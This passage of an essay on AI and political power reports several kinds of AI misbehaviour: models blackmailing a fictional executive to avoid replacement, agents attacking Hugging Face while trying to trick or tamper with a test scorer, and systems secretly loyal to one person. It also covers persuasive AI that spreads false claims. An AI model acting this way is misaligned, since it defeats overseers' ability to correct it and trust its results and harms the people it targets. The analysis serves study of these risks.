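The interviews are poor evidence that the models have a stable wish for influence. Eleos found Claude Opus 4 extremely suggestible, and its statements about its own consciousness and moral status could change dramatically depending on the conversation. The model also learned from human writing about rights, and Anthropic's training shaped how it talks about itself. Asking the model what it would like to change prompts it to name something. The evidence would be stronger if a model raised the subject during unrelated work, kept to the same request when users discouraged it, and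 gave something up to get what it asked for.

In experiments Anthropic ran in 2025, models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive, often to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. The results suggest that a model can act against people to keep its position, but they don't show how often it would do so in a real post, or whether it would try to gain a position it never had.

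### How much of Moltbook came from humans

For a few days in early 2026, AI agents seemed to be organising against humanity on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum open only to AI agents. More than 150,000 registered within three days of its launch on 28 January. Some posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Others founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and people feared that the agents were inventing a secret language.

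Humans played a much larger part in this than the screenshots suggested. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. The software behind the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of four, five, four and five hours scores about 0.1, while one with gaps of one, one, one and seventeen hours scores about 1.5.

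Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign that they acted autonomously. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest were in between. None of the six themes that drew the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle group.

The site shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners had to log their agents in again. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. Li concludes that people had been sustaining this content, though the novelty may also have worn off.

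Posting times don't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote a post. Technical faults can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person can schedule propaganda at regular intervals. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. In one passage the human-run agents return first because logging in took manual work, while in another the agents that posted regularly return first because they needed no such work. Even an agent that nobody interrupted followed posting suggestions from the website and a personality file that its owner could write. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but there is little reason to read the manifestos as the agents' own political programme.

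The agents also lacked more basic political skills. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly adapted to each other, that no agent remained influential for long, and that the group never reached a stable consensus. They attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. A group that cannot remember its own agreements will struggle to bargain with others.

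### Unauthorised actions and their motives

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and in July about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how their test's automated scorer worked. A summary of the same name by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that this was the reason agents most often gave for joining, and that they hoped to trick or tamper with the scorer. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

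Judging by their written reasoning, these agents were acting to get a passing score. Their influence was a side effect of the task, although on a large and harmful scale. The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts, but nearly all of the data came from a single week, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by another investigator, calls the attack "a major warning shot". The agents' apparent motive is not very reassuring either, because an agent that will attack a company to pass a test might also put pressure on an official who stood between it and a finished task.

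Nothing found so far amounts to an AI system seeking political power. Models have asked for a voice when interviewers invited them to, people prompted much of the political talk on Moltbook, and the agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test. METR's *Progress Report*, which predates that attack, also reported no known case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. But few researchers have looked specifically for political ambition. A good test would be to place the same agent in several public bodies, with different tasks, and see whether it keeps trying to gain more say over their decisions.

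### Power that humans grant

An AI can gain political power without wanting it. The simplest route is for humans to grant it. The governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates have given AI systems titles, and a legislature could give them real powers. Lawmakers might also give AI systems rights for practical reasons, much as they let companies own property, or a court might decide that an existing law already covers AI systems.

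Giving AI systems the vote could have large effects even if they were indifferent to having it. Suppose a country with five million voters gave a vote to every running copy of a recognised AI. A company that started five million copies would then control half the electorate, if the copies voted as it wished. The law would also be difficult to repeal, because a majority for repeal might need the copies' support.

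An AI could gain power by this route without ambition, but asking for power might make people more likely to grant it. People may also build systems that ask. Buyers may find a digital companion more convincing if it expresses wishes of its own, including a wish for freedom, and a company could supply that behaviour without knowing whether the system has any real desires. But persistent demands could instead persuade legislators that granting rights would be dangerous.

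### Power that people give up piece by piece

AI can gain power without anyone deciding to give it power, if many people each hand over a small part of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes this process and argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in public life. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

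Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 10% from AI companies. A general strike would soon hurt it badly, so it has to take workers seriously. If the shares were reversed, the government could survive a strike quite easily, but not a threat by the companies to move their data centres abroad. Citizens would keep the right to vote but lose much of the bargaining power that helps make governments respect election results.

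Ministries and companies adopt AI software because it is cheaper or faster, and any that refuse may fall behind their competitors. None of this requires an AI to want anything. Kulveit and colleagues place their argument alongside earlier warnings, including one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning makes societies better at getting what they can measure. A welfare office, for example, might cut its average waiting time every year while more and more people with complicated cases gave up.

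*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technology will keep advancing while humans lose power. The assumption matters because if AI weakened a country's institutions badly enough, the country might no longer be able to keep its power stations running or pay for new data centres, and development would slow down. A gradual change also gives people time to react. A legislature could require ministries to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, as hospitals keep generators for power cuts. But every year without a failure would make the spare staff look like a waste of money.

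### Human factions that use AI to take power

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups. They extend the earlier point about software that never refuses an order, arguing that advanced AI could replace enough soldiers, police and civil servants for a small group, or even one person, to take control without their cooperation.

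Davidson and his colleagues identify three main risks. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person and would help that person at the decisive moment. A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, weapons development or cyberattacks before anyone else could respond.

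In the first and third cases the AI needs no ambition, and perfect obedience makes it more dangerous. A secretly loyal system is harder to classify. If it favoured its patron in every ministry that used it, it would have the stable disposition that defines seeking influence, but a person who wanted power would have given it that disposition. Investigators who found such a system would have to look for that person as well as correct the software.

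A faction would still face resistance that software cannot easily remove. Other countries might refuse to recognise the new government, staff at the AI company might expose the plan, and rivals might have AI systems of their own. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI in coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several parts of government. The last measure resembles the separation of powers, because a parliament without AI might be unable to check a president who has it.

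### Persuasion

AI systems can also gain influence by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well they do this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

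In most groups, the best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The shifts below are average differences from the control group, in points.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
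| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed but did not close the gap. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

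Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while an elite debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was giving them false information.

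In the fourth experiment, participants made a real but small financial decision about how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity raised it by about 7 pence, less than a third as much.

Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The remaining 1.9 points are on a scale of agreement and can't be read as a share of votes, since many people can move slightly without changing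 which party they support.

Timing and repetition may therefore matter more than skill. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before an election, and people who use the same chatbot every day could hear its views hundreds of times. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Campaigns would also have trouble getting people to take part. The researchers paid their participants, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes reading a campaign's messages. The experiments also involved strangers, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could out-argue a minister's long-trusted adviser.

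The researchers in these experiments told the models what to argue for, so the models needed no political aims. A party would do the same in an election. Even if every party had access to the best models, the companies supplying them would have some influence over the outcome, since they can decide which positions their models will refuse to defend.

An AI would not need aims of its own to promote a cause that somebody else had chosen. A chatbot might nudge users towards giving AI systems more authority while helping them with their taxes or a school essay. Researchers could look for this by collecting a model's conversations on thousands of unrelated subjects and checking whether its advice tended to favour AI authority. If it did, they would still have to find out whether the model had developed the tendency by itself or somebody had trained it in.

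## Whether rule by an AI could be legitimate

An AI system could come to power through a vote in parliament, many small delegations of authority or the help of a faction, and none of these would show that people ought to obey it. Legitimacy was already a practical question in October 2025, when *Government by AI*, a commentary from the anti-corruption research centre U4, said that nobody yet knew who would explain Diella's decisions or answer for its errors.

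The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes an authority's directive, which is a reason to do something, from a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something. If a state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a new duty because the state set the limit. A tax program that correctly shows someone owes €900 has no such authority, because her duty to pay comes from the tax law. An AI would have authority of its own only if its decisions created such duties.

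### The argument from better decisions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the account of authority most favourable to an AI. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

Suppose forty farmers pump water from one river during a drought. Each wants to save her crop but also has reason not to dry out the river for the farms downstream, and none of them can see how much the others are pumping. An AI system reads every gauge and sends each farm a daily schedule. If following it lets the farmers save more crops and keep the river flowing, then on Raz's account they may have a duty to follow it, even on a day when one of them thinks she could safely pump for another hour. She shouldn't weigh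 the reasons for her opinion against the schedule, because the schedule already reflects those reasons. Raz calls such directives pre-emptive. They replace only the reasons they were meant to take into account, so she may still pump outside the schedule to put out a fire in her barn.

The case for AI authority then runs as follows:

1. An authority is legitimate in a domain if people there act better on their own reasons by following it than by using their own judgement, if it is not more important that they decide for themselves, and if they can know both of these things.
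2. In some domain, people would act better on their own reasons by following an AI.
3. Nothing in that domain requires people to decide for themselves.
4. People could reliably find out that the AI helps them and that the domain is of this kind.
5. An AI could therefore be a legitimate authority in that domain.

The argument does not depend on what the authority is made of, or on whether it is conscious or a citizen. However, its opening premise is too strong. Placani (2021) notes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz himself did not think his conditions were always sufficient. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception cannot convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* reaches a similar conclusion. If an engineer in a neighbouring country wrote a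 better pumping schedule than the elected river board, most people would still say that she had no right to give the farmers orders.

Placani also distinguishes acting as if an authority were legitimate from believing that it is. Evidence that the schedule saves crops supports only the first. The difference hardly matters to a farmer deciding whether to pump, but it matters a good deal if the state fines her for disobedience, because the state is then assuming that she really had a duty to obey.

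The claim that an AI could help people act on their own reasons is most plausible for coordination problems, such as sharing a river. But it may hold for some people and not others. A retired hydrologist might manage her pump better than the system does, and the system would then have authority over her neighbours but not over her. Such patchy authority is awkward for a government. Viehoff points out in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that political authority has to bind most members of a community, and that the same body has to bind them all.

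People have a right to make some choices themselves, even if they make them badly. A program that picked happier marriages than people do would still have no right to assign spouses. Communities can also value making their own decisions, even about technical matters such as pumping schedules. Farmers around Valencia in Spain elect the members of a water tribunal that has settled their disputes for centuries, and they might reasonably keep it even if software could allocate the water slightly better. Placani argues that people may have no common scale for comparing the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves.

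Finding out which AI deserves obedience is the hardest part. Viehoff argues that following an expert helps people only if they are better at identifying the expert than at solving the original problem. Suppose a farmer makes the right decision 70% of the time on her own, while one AI system is right 90% of the time and another 40%. If she picks the better system with probability *p* and follows it, her chance of being right is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.7 only if *p* is above 0.6. If the better system were right only 80% of the time, *p* would have to be above 0.75.

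People can often judge an expert by results, as when someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different, because a person can check someone else's moral judgements only against her own. The farmers could count the crops that the schedule saved, but they could not check in the same way whether the system was right to let an orchard die to keep a wetland alive. Farmers with different values would choose different systems to obey.

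### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

A surgeon may know far better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) uses medicine to introduce the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Estlund argues that being correct about what the law should be does not by itself give someone the right to rule.

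Estlund grants that some people know more about politics than others, but he argues that reasonable people can doubt who they are. If one religion were true, its priests would know best how to live, but that would not entitle them to rule unbelievers. Estlund holds that a justification of political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken views still qualify. A citizen who distrusts an AI because a foreign company trained it may be underestimating the system, but she is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's account her objection counts.

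Viehoff reports that critics doubt there is a principled way to separate qualified from disqualified views. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's requirement does not block every argument for rule by experts. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes another reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who denies committing the fallacy. He argues that incompetent people have no right to power over others, which does not imply that competent people have one. This argument might justify taking control of contracts away from a corrupt procurement office. It would not by itself justify giving that control to a program, since a foreign auditor or a panel of judges might also do the job.

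Viehoff's distinction between two uses of expertise offers a better answer. Expertise may be a reason to obey someone, or a reason to appoint someone to a post that people already have other reasons to obey. The second kind of claim is much easier to defend for an AI, and Estlund's account of democracy seems to leave room for it. He compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A verdict normally binds the jailer even if it is wrong, because a trial tends to find the truth and people of many outlooks can accept the procedure. A coin toss would be equally fair to the defendant, but it would not bind the jailer because it does not tend to find the truth. If an elected parliament created a post for an AI, had good evidence that the AI would do the job well, and could abolish the post, citizens might have a similar duty to obey the AI's decisions. The authority would then come from parliament,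 and the AI's ability would only explain why parliament had chosen it.

A company might instead argue that people consent to an AI's authority by using a service it runs. David Hume made the classic objection to this kind of argument in the eighteenth century, comparing someone who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship by others, who must either obey the captain or jump into the sea. A person who can get a birth certificate only through a government website is in a similar position.

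### Equality, explanations and the power to object

Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on equality. People have different interests, and each tends to see the common good from the viewpoint of her own life. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that citizens under a much more capable system might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was. If it gave hospitals in the north 30% less money per patient, for example, northerners might not know whether the reason was lower costs, a mistake or prejudice.

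A defender could answer that an AI, unlike a king, would put no citizen above any other. But the people who write its instructions would be above the rest, and being equal only in having no say is a poor sort of equality. Estlund makes a similar point about deciding elections by coin toss, where everyone has an equal chance of influencing the result because that chance is zero.

Courts and central banks offer a more promising comparison. Citizens do not vote on individual judgments or interest rates, but they have an equal vote for the legislature that writes the laws and the bank's mandate. An AI with a limited mandate could fit into the same arrangement, provided the legislature could change that mandate in practice as well as on paper. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, so a slave with a kind master is still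 unfree. On this view, an AI that nobody could overrule would dominate its subjects however well it treated them.

The people subject to an AI's power may also be owed an explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) discusses philosopher Seth Lazar's work on "automatic authorities", systems that largely determine what people may know and have, and what their options are. Lazar holds that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over her is legitimate.

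Secrecy and complexity both make it hard to find out why an AI reached a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, in sentencing, although the developer treated its method as a trade secret. According to Rost, the court required warnings about the tool's limitations and let judges use the scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. A legislature could refuse to buy secret software, but complexity is harder to deal with, because even the developers of a large model often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer.

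Judges cannot report what happened in their brains either. The law requires them to give reasons that support their rulings, and a higher court can overturn a ruling that lacks such reasons. Officials could hold an AI to the same standard, and could also run a test that is impossible with a judge. Suppose a letter refuses an applicant housing benefit because her income is above the limit. A reviewer can lower the income below the limit in a copy of her file and run the program again. If the program still refuses her, the letter did not give the real reason. Abiri suggests other substitutes where full explanations are impossible, including stable published principles, short letters in plain language and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These would work well for benefits but less well for a decision to build a dam, which may combine hundreds of considerations.

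In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worries that government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy," could improve public decisions and still leave citizens less able to take part in or understand them, and so less able to contest them. Explaining a decision to someone does not remove this worry if that person has no realistic way to object.

The usual reply is that few citizens follow monetary policy or read court judgments, and that they rely on journalists, opposition parties and lawyers instead. They do, but this only helps as long as those people can follow the decisions. The number of decisions matters too. Suppose an agency's AI decides a million claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in twenty of the people affected appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 1,000 mistakes and leaves 19,000. The agency would find more mistakes by checking a random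 sample, working out which rule caused each error and reopening every case that rule affected. Abiri similarly recommends remedies that change the rules as well as individual outcomes.

### An authority that nobody can assess

Most of these replies assume that somebody can judge the AI's work. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. That would no longer be true if the ruler were a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human or institution across most of the subjects that governments deal with.

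Rost imagines such a system under favourable conditions. It tries to do its job, a constitution confines it to one domain, humans can override or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost then applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system, whether it dominates them, whether its scope stays limited, and whether government could survive its failure. The system fails four of them because of the arrangement itself, not the current state of technology. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, its tendency to take on more work and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and domination, would require new political theory.

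Central banks are subject to several checks, and one can make up for the weakness of another. A bank may publish obscure minutes, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint her. But all these checks depend on someone outside the bank being able to tell good monetary policy from bad. If nobody could judge a superintelligent system's decisions in this way, its published reasons, its testimony and the threat of dismissal would all become less useful at the same time.

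The system's limits would also come under pressure. Legislators who saw it manage floods well would have good reason to let it manage droughts, and then farming. In an emergency it might act outside its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the action had worked. Rost compares the system with the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took full powers in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused, which might not be true of a superintelligent system.

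Rost anticipates the objection that such a system was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. But Rost illustrates each test with a different institution, so the examples do not show how any one institution would do on all six tests. Rost also treats failing one test as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that existing institutions do not fully satisfy them all. Applied strictly, that standard would probably rule out central banks too.

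People can also check some answers that they could not have found. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 does. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results, but many political questions can't be judged that way. A pension reform may take forty years to show its effects, and even then its supporters and opponents will disagree about what counts as success.

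The argument is strongest against giving a superintelligent system broad authority. It is weaker against a narrow system whose work specialists can evaluate, though Rost warns that checks could begin to fail together wherever AI capabilities grow faster than people's means of understanding them.

### Letting the public write the rules

Citizens who cannot follow an AI's individual decisions might still choose the principles behind them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model learns to revise and judge its answers according to a written list of principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, welcomes the openness of such a list but objects that a private company wrote it, in effect asking the public to trust the company with political choices.

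Abiri proposes that the public draft the list of principles through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers of the most advanced models would then have to use it in training any model that operates in the country, whether a government or a company runs it. The plan also includes special AI courts and a compliance system. Abiri presents it as a thought experiment that assumes training on written principles works as developers claim.

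In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. It did about as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained on the company's own list, and showed less social bias. This suggests that the public can help draft a model's principles without making the model worse. It doesn't show that the participants had authority to write rules for everyone else, since nobody had elected them.

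Even if the public wrote an AI's principles, the AI would have a good deal of discretion in applying them. "Treat people fairly" and "respect property" may both be popular, but they conflict when a city wants to demolish a house to build a hospital. A majority could also approve principles that harm a minority, so a public AI constitution would need limits, much like an ordinary constitution. A developer might also leave a small country's market rather than train a separate model for it.

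### An AI that sets interest rates

Suppose parliament gives an AI the power to set the central bank's interest rate, with a published mandate to keep inflation close to 2% and avoid unnecessary unemployment. This is one of the better candidates for AI authority. People don't expect to set interest rates themselves, and many countries have already taken the decision away from elected politicians, who are tempted to cut rates before an election.

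Parliament would make the main moral choice when it decided how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. The AI would work out how to achieve that balance. Viehoff gives the example of a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to help someone having a heart attack. The passenger already has a duty to help, and the doctor only needs to know how. Moral and technical choices are harder to separate for interest rates, since a rise hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, but a mandate can settle much of the moral question in advance.

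The AI could also give useful reasons. Economists often compare interest rates with a formula that John Taylor published in 1993:

*i* = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y* + 2

Here *i* is the interest rate, π is inflation, and *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its sustainable level. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% below its sustainable level, the formula gives 6.5%. If the AI chose 5.5%, it would have to explain the difference, for example by forecasting that energy prices would fall. Economists could check the forecast a year later.

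Proving that the AI was better than a human committee would take much longer. Suppose the committee has kept inflation within its target range in 60% of quarters, and the AI would manage 70%. Even if each quarter were an independent trial, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level would require about 180 quarters, or 45 years. Testing the AI's forecasts alongside the committee's before giving it any power would be quicker, but would not show how the economy would respond to its decisions. It is also hard to prove that the present committees are the best available. Their authority rests mostly on a lawful appointment, a public mandate and reasonable competence, which an AI could also have.

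Homeowners could not appeal against an interest rate set by an AI, just as they cannot appeal against the central bank's rate now. Parliament could instead keep a power to override the AI in public, as the British Treasury can override the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances. It could also remove the AI and return the decision to a human committee, if the bank still had people who knew how to set rates. It would have to watch the people who ran the system, since anyone who learned of a decision a day early could make a fortune in the bond market.

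### An AI that decides whether to go to war

Suppose parliament gives an AI the power to decide whether the country goes to war. The AI has read every intelligence report, does not want to win the next election, and has no pride to defend. Human leaders have started many disastrous wars, so an AI could conceivably do better.

Parliament could give the AI a mandate to protect the country, but that would not settle how many soldiers' lives a border province is worth, or whether to defend an ally who provoked the attack. Citizens disagree on these moral questions, and Viehoff's doubts about identifying a moral expert apply fully to them. A track record would help little, because wars are rare, each is different, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the country had stayed out. In the wargames described earlier, language models' advice about escalation also changed with factors such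 as the language they reasoned in.

The requirement that people sometimes decide for themselves also matters much more for war than for interest rates. A country at war asks some citizens to kill and risk death in the name of all its citizens. It is hard to see how the war could be theirs if neither they nor anyone they elected chose it.

An AI's reasons for going to war would be particularly hard to check because intelligence is secret, though it would be unfair to demand perfect openness from an AI when governments do not always give honest reasons for wars. Parliament could hear an appeal before the first attack if there was time, but a later ruling could not reverse any deaths. Parliament could also switch the AI off after the attack, but this might not end the war because the enemy could keep fighting.

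Two narrower arrangements are easier to justify. Parliament could define an armed attack in advance and let the AI order a limited defence if one occurred. Parliament would then have made most of the decision. Or it could require both its own consent and the AI's before the country started a war. An AI with only a veto could not take the country to war by itself. But a wrong veto could leave an ally undefended, so parliament would need a way to overrule it.

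| Condition | AI that sets interest rates | AI that decides on war |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clear: parliament can set a target and limits | Clear only for narrow cases, such as an attack defined in advance |
| Reasons | Good: specialists can check forecasts and results | Poor: much evidence is secret and the moral questions are open |
| Appeal | Not for individuals, but parliament can override a rate | Useful only before the fighting starts |
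| Removal | Possible if a human committee can take over | Possible, but removal may not end the war |

### What people think of AI rule

People might accept an AI's authority whether or not it was rightful. In an early and widely quoted survey, IE University in Spain polled about 2,500 adults in eight European countries in January 2019. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

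In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were against. Support had not necessarily doubled since the earlier survey, because the new question combined AI with fewer politicians, and some people may have wanted only fewer politicians. It was also about some seats in parliament, while the earlier question was about important decisions in general.

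Both surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most people had never used a language model. A later American survey found much less enthusiasm. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults what role AI should play in various activities, and about 60% said it should play no role at all in deciding how to govern the country. The difference may come from the country, the wording or people's experience of chatbots, and these surveys are not enough to separate those effects.

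In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people judged different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants thought the existing arrangement, run by politicians, gave citizens the most say. They rated a combination of politicians and AI about as highly for the quality of the process and the results, and considered decisions by AI alone the least legitimate. This suggests that people may tolerate AI in government more readily if humans remain involved, though they may react differently to living under such an arrangement than to reading about an imaginary one.

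People may not accept an AI's authority just because it performs well. Abiri points to social media platforms, which gave people far more ways to publish and organise, yet faced growing anger over who had let a few companies set the rules for public speech. Research on courts and the police has found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they get a hearing and an explanation they can understand. Abiri therefore recommends making rules for AI in institutions that people already recognise, explaining those rules in familiar terms, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions.

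Acceptance makes governing easier but cannot make a government rightful. A majority might approve of an AI that treated a minority badly, and the minority would still have a complaint. People might also approve because they knew nothing about its mistakes, or disliked their politicians so much that any replacement looked better. Disapproval is not decisive either, since a court that protects an unpopular defendant may be doing what it should.

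An AI in power could also influence what people thought of it. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that it would be good at this, and it could argue its own case whenever a citizen asked about her taxes or benefits. Surveys would then partly measure how persuasive the AI was. To find out what its citizens thought, a country would need newspapers, opposition parties and pollsters that did not depend on the AI.

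## Whether AI systems could be owed political representation

An AI with no right to govern anyone might still have a right to be heard, as a child does. Parliaments often make decisions about beings who cannot vote, and people disagree about what legislators owe them. The case for including AI systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those whose interests a collective decision affects, or who have to live under it, have a claim to representation when others make it.
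2. Some AI systems may come to have interests.
3. Collective decisions would affect those systems, or the systems would have to live under them.
4. Some AI systems may therefore come to have a claim to representation.

The conclusion is modest, because representation can mean much less than a vote and the word "may" leaves open whether any AI will ever qualify.

### Being affected and being subject to the law

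The opening premise combines two principles that can give different answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. The all-subjected principle limits that say to those who must obey the decision. If a country dams a river, farmers across the border may lose their water without having any duty to obey the country's laws, so only the all-affected principle would give them a say.

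The all-affected principle explains why the farmers have a complaint, but it is very broad. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can know whom a decision will affect before knowing what the options are and which will win. He thought that the principle, applied strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Its defenders often reply that a person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. On that view, an AI with a welfare of its own would have a strong claim to a say on a law about deleting old models, but no claim to a say on the dates of school holidays.

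Whether the all-subjected principle covers AI systems depends on what it means to be subject to a law. If it means having legal duties, no AI is subject to the law today, because the law puts the duties on the people who make and use the software. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would void any attempt to hold an AI liable. If it means that the state can use force against you, an AI might qualify, since a court can order a company to delete a model. But that reading might also cover cows, since the state can order a farmer to slaughter a sick one, and few defenders of the principle think cows should have the vote.

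A plan to give AI systems some rights but not others might let an AI own property and sign contracts but not vote. The AI would then have to pay its debts, and probably taxes, without political representation. Companies also pay taxes without voting, but a company has no interests apart from those of the people behind it, most of whom can vote somewhere. That reason for denying companies a vote would not apply to an AI with interests of its own.

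One could also accept that an AI's interests matter but hold that legislators owe it only consideration, not representation. A conscientious legislator can consider the suffering of chickens without anyone in the chamber to speak for them. But legislators tend to overlook those who can neither complain nor vote them out. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) gives factory farming as an example of what to avoid with digital minds. If representation is mainly meant to ensure that legislators consider an interest, the claim to it is strongest where they would otherwise have reasons to ignore that interest, as they would if an AI's suffering were profitable.

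### Whether an AI could have interests

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have interests. Some think that only beings with feelings have them, so an AI would have to be conscious. Others think that having preferences is enough, which would be a much easier test for software to pass. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe a mind designed to want only that at least fourteen stars exist. That preference is already satisfied, so no parliament could do anything for the mind. They also warn that giving every agent's preferences equal weight may count a digital thermostat as heavily as a complex mind. A bare preference is therefore a poor basis for a political claim. The ability to suffer, or long-term plans that others could frustrate, would be a better one.

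Nobody knows whether an AI system will ever deserve the same treatment as a human being. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The article adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The survey's figure is not the probability that an AI will deserve such treatment, because AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness and an inner experience could be as slight as an insect's.

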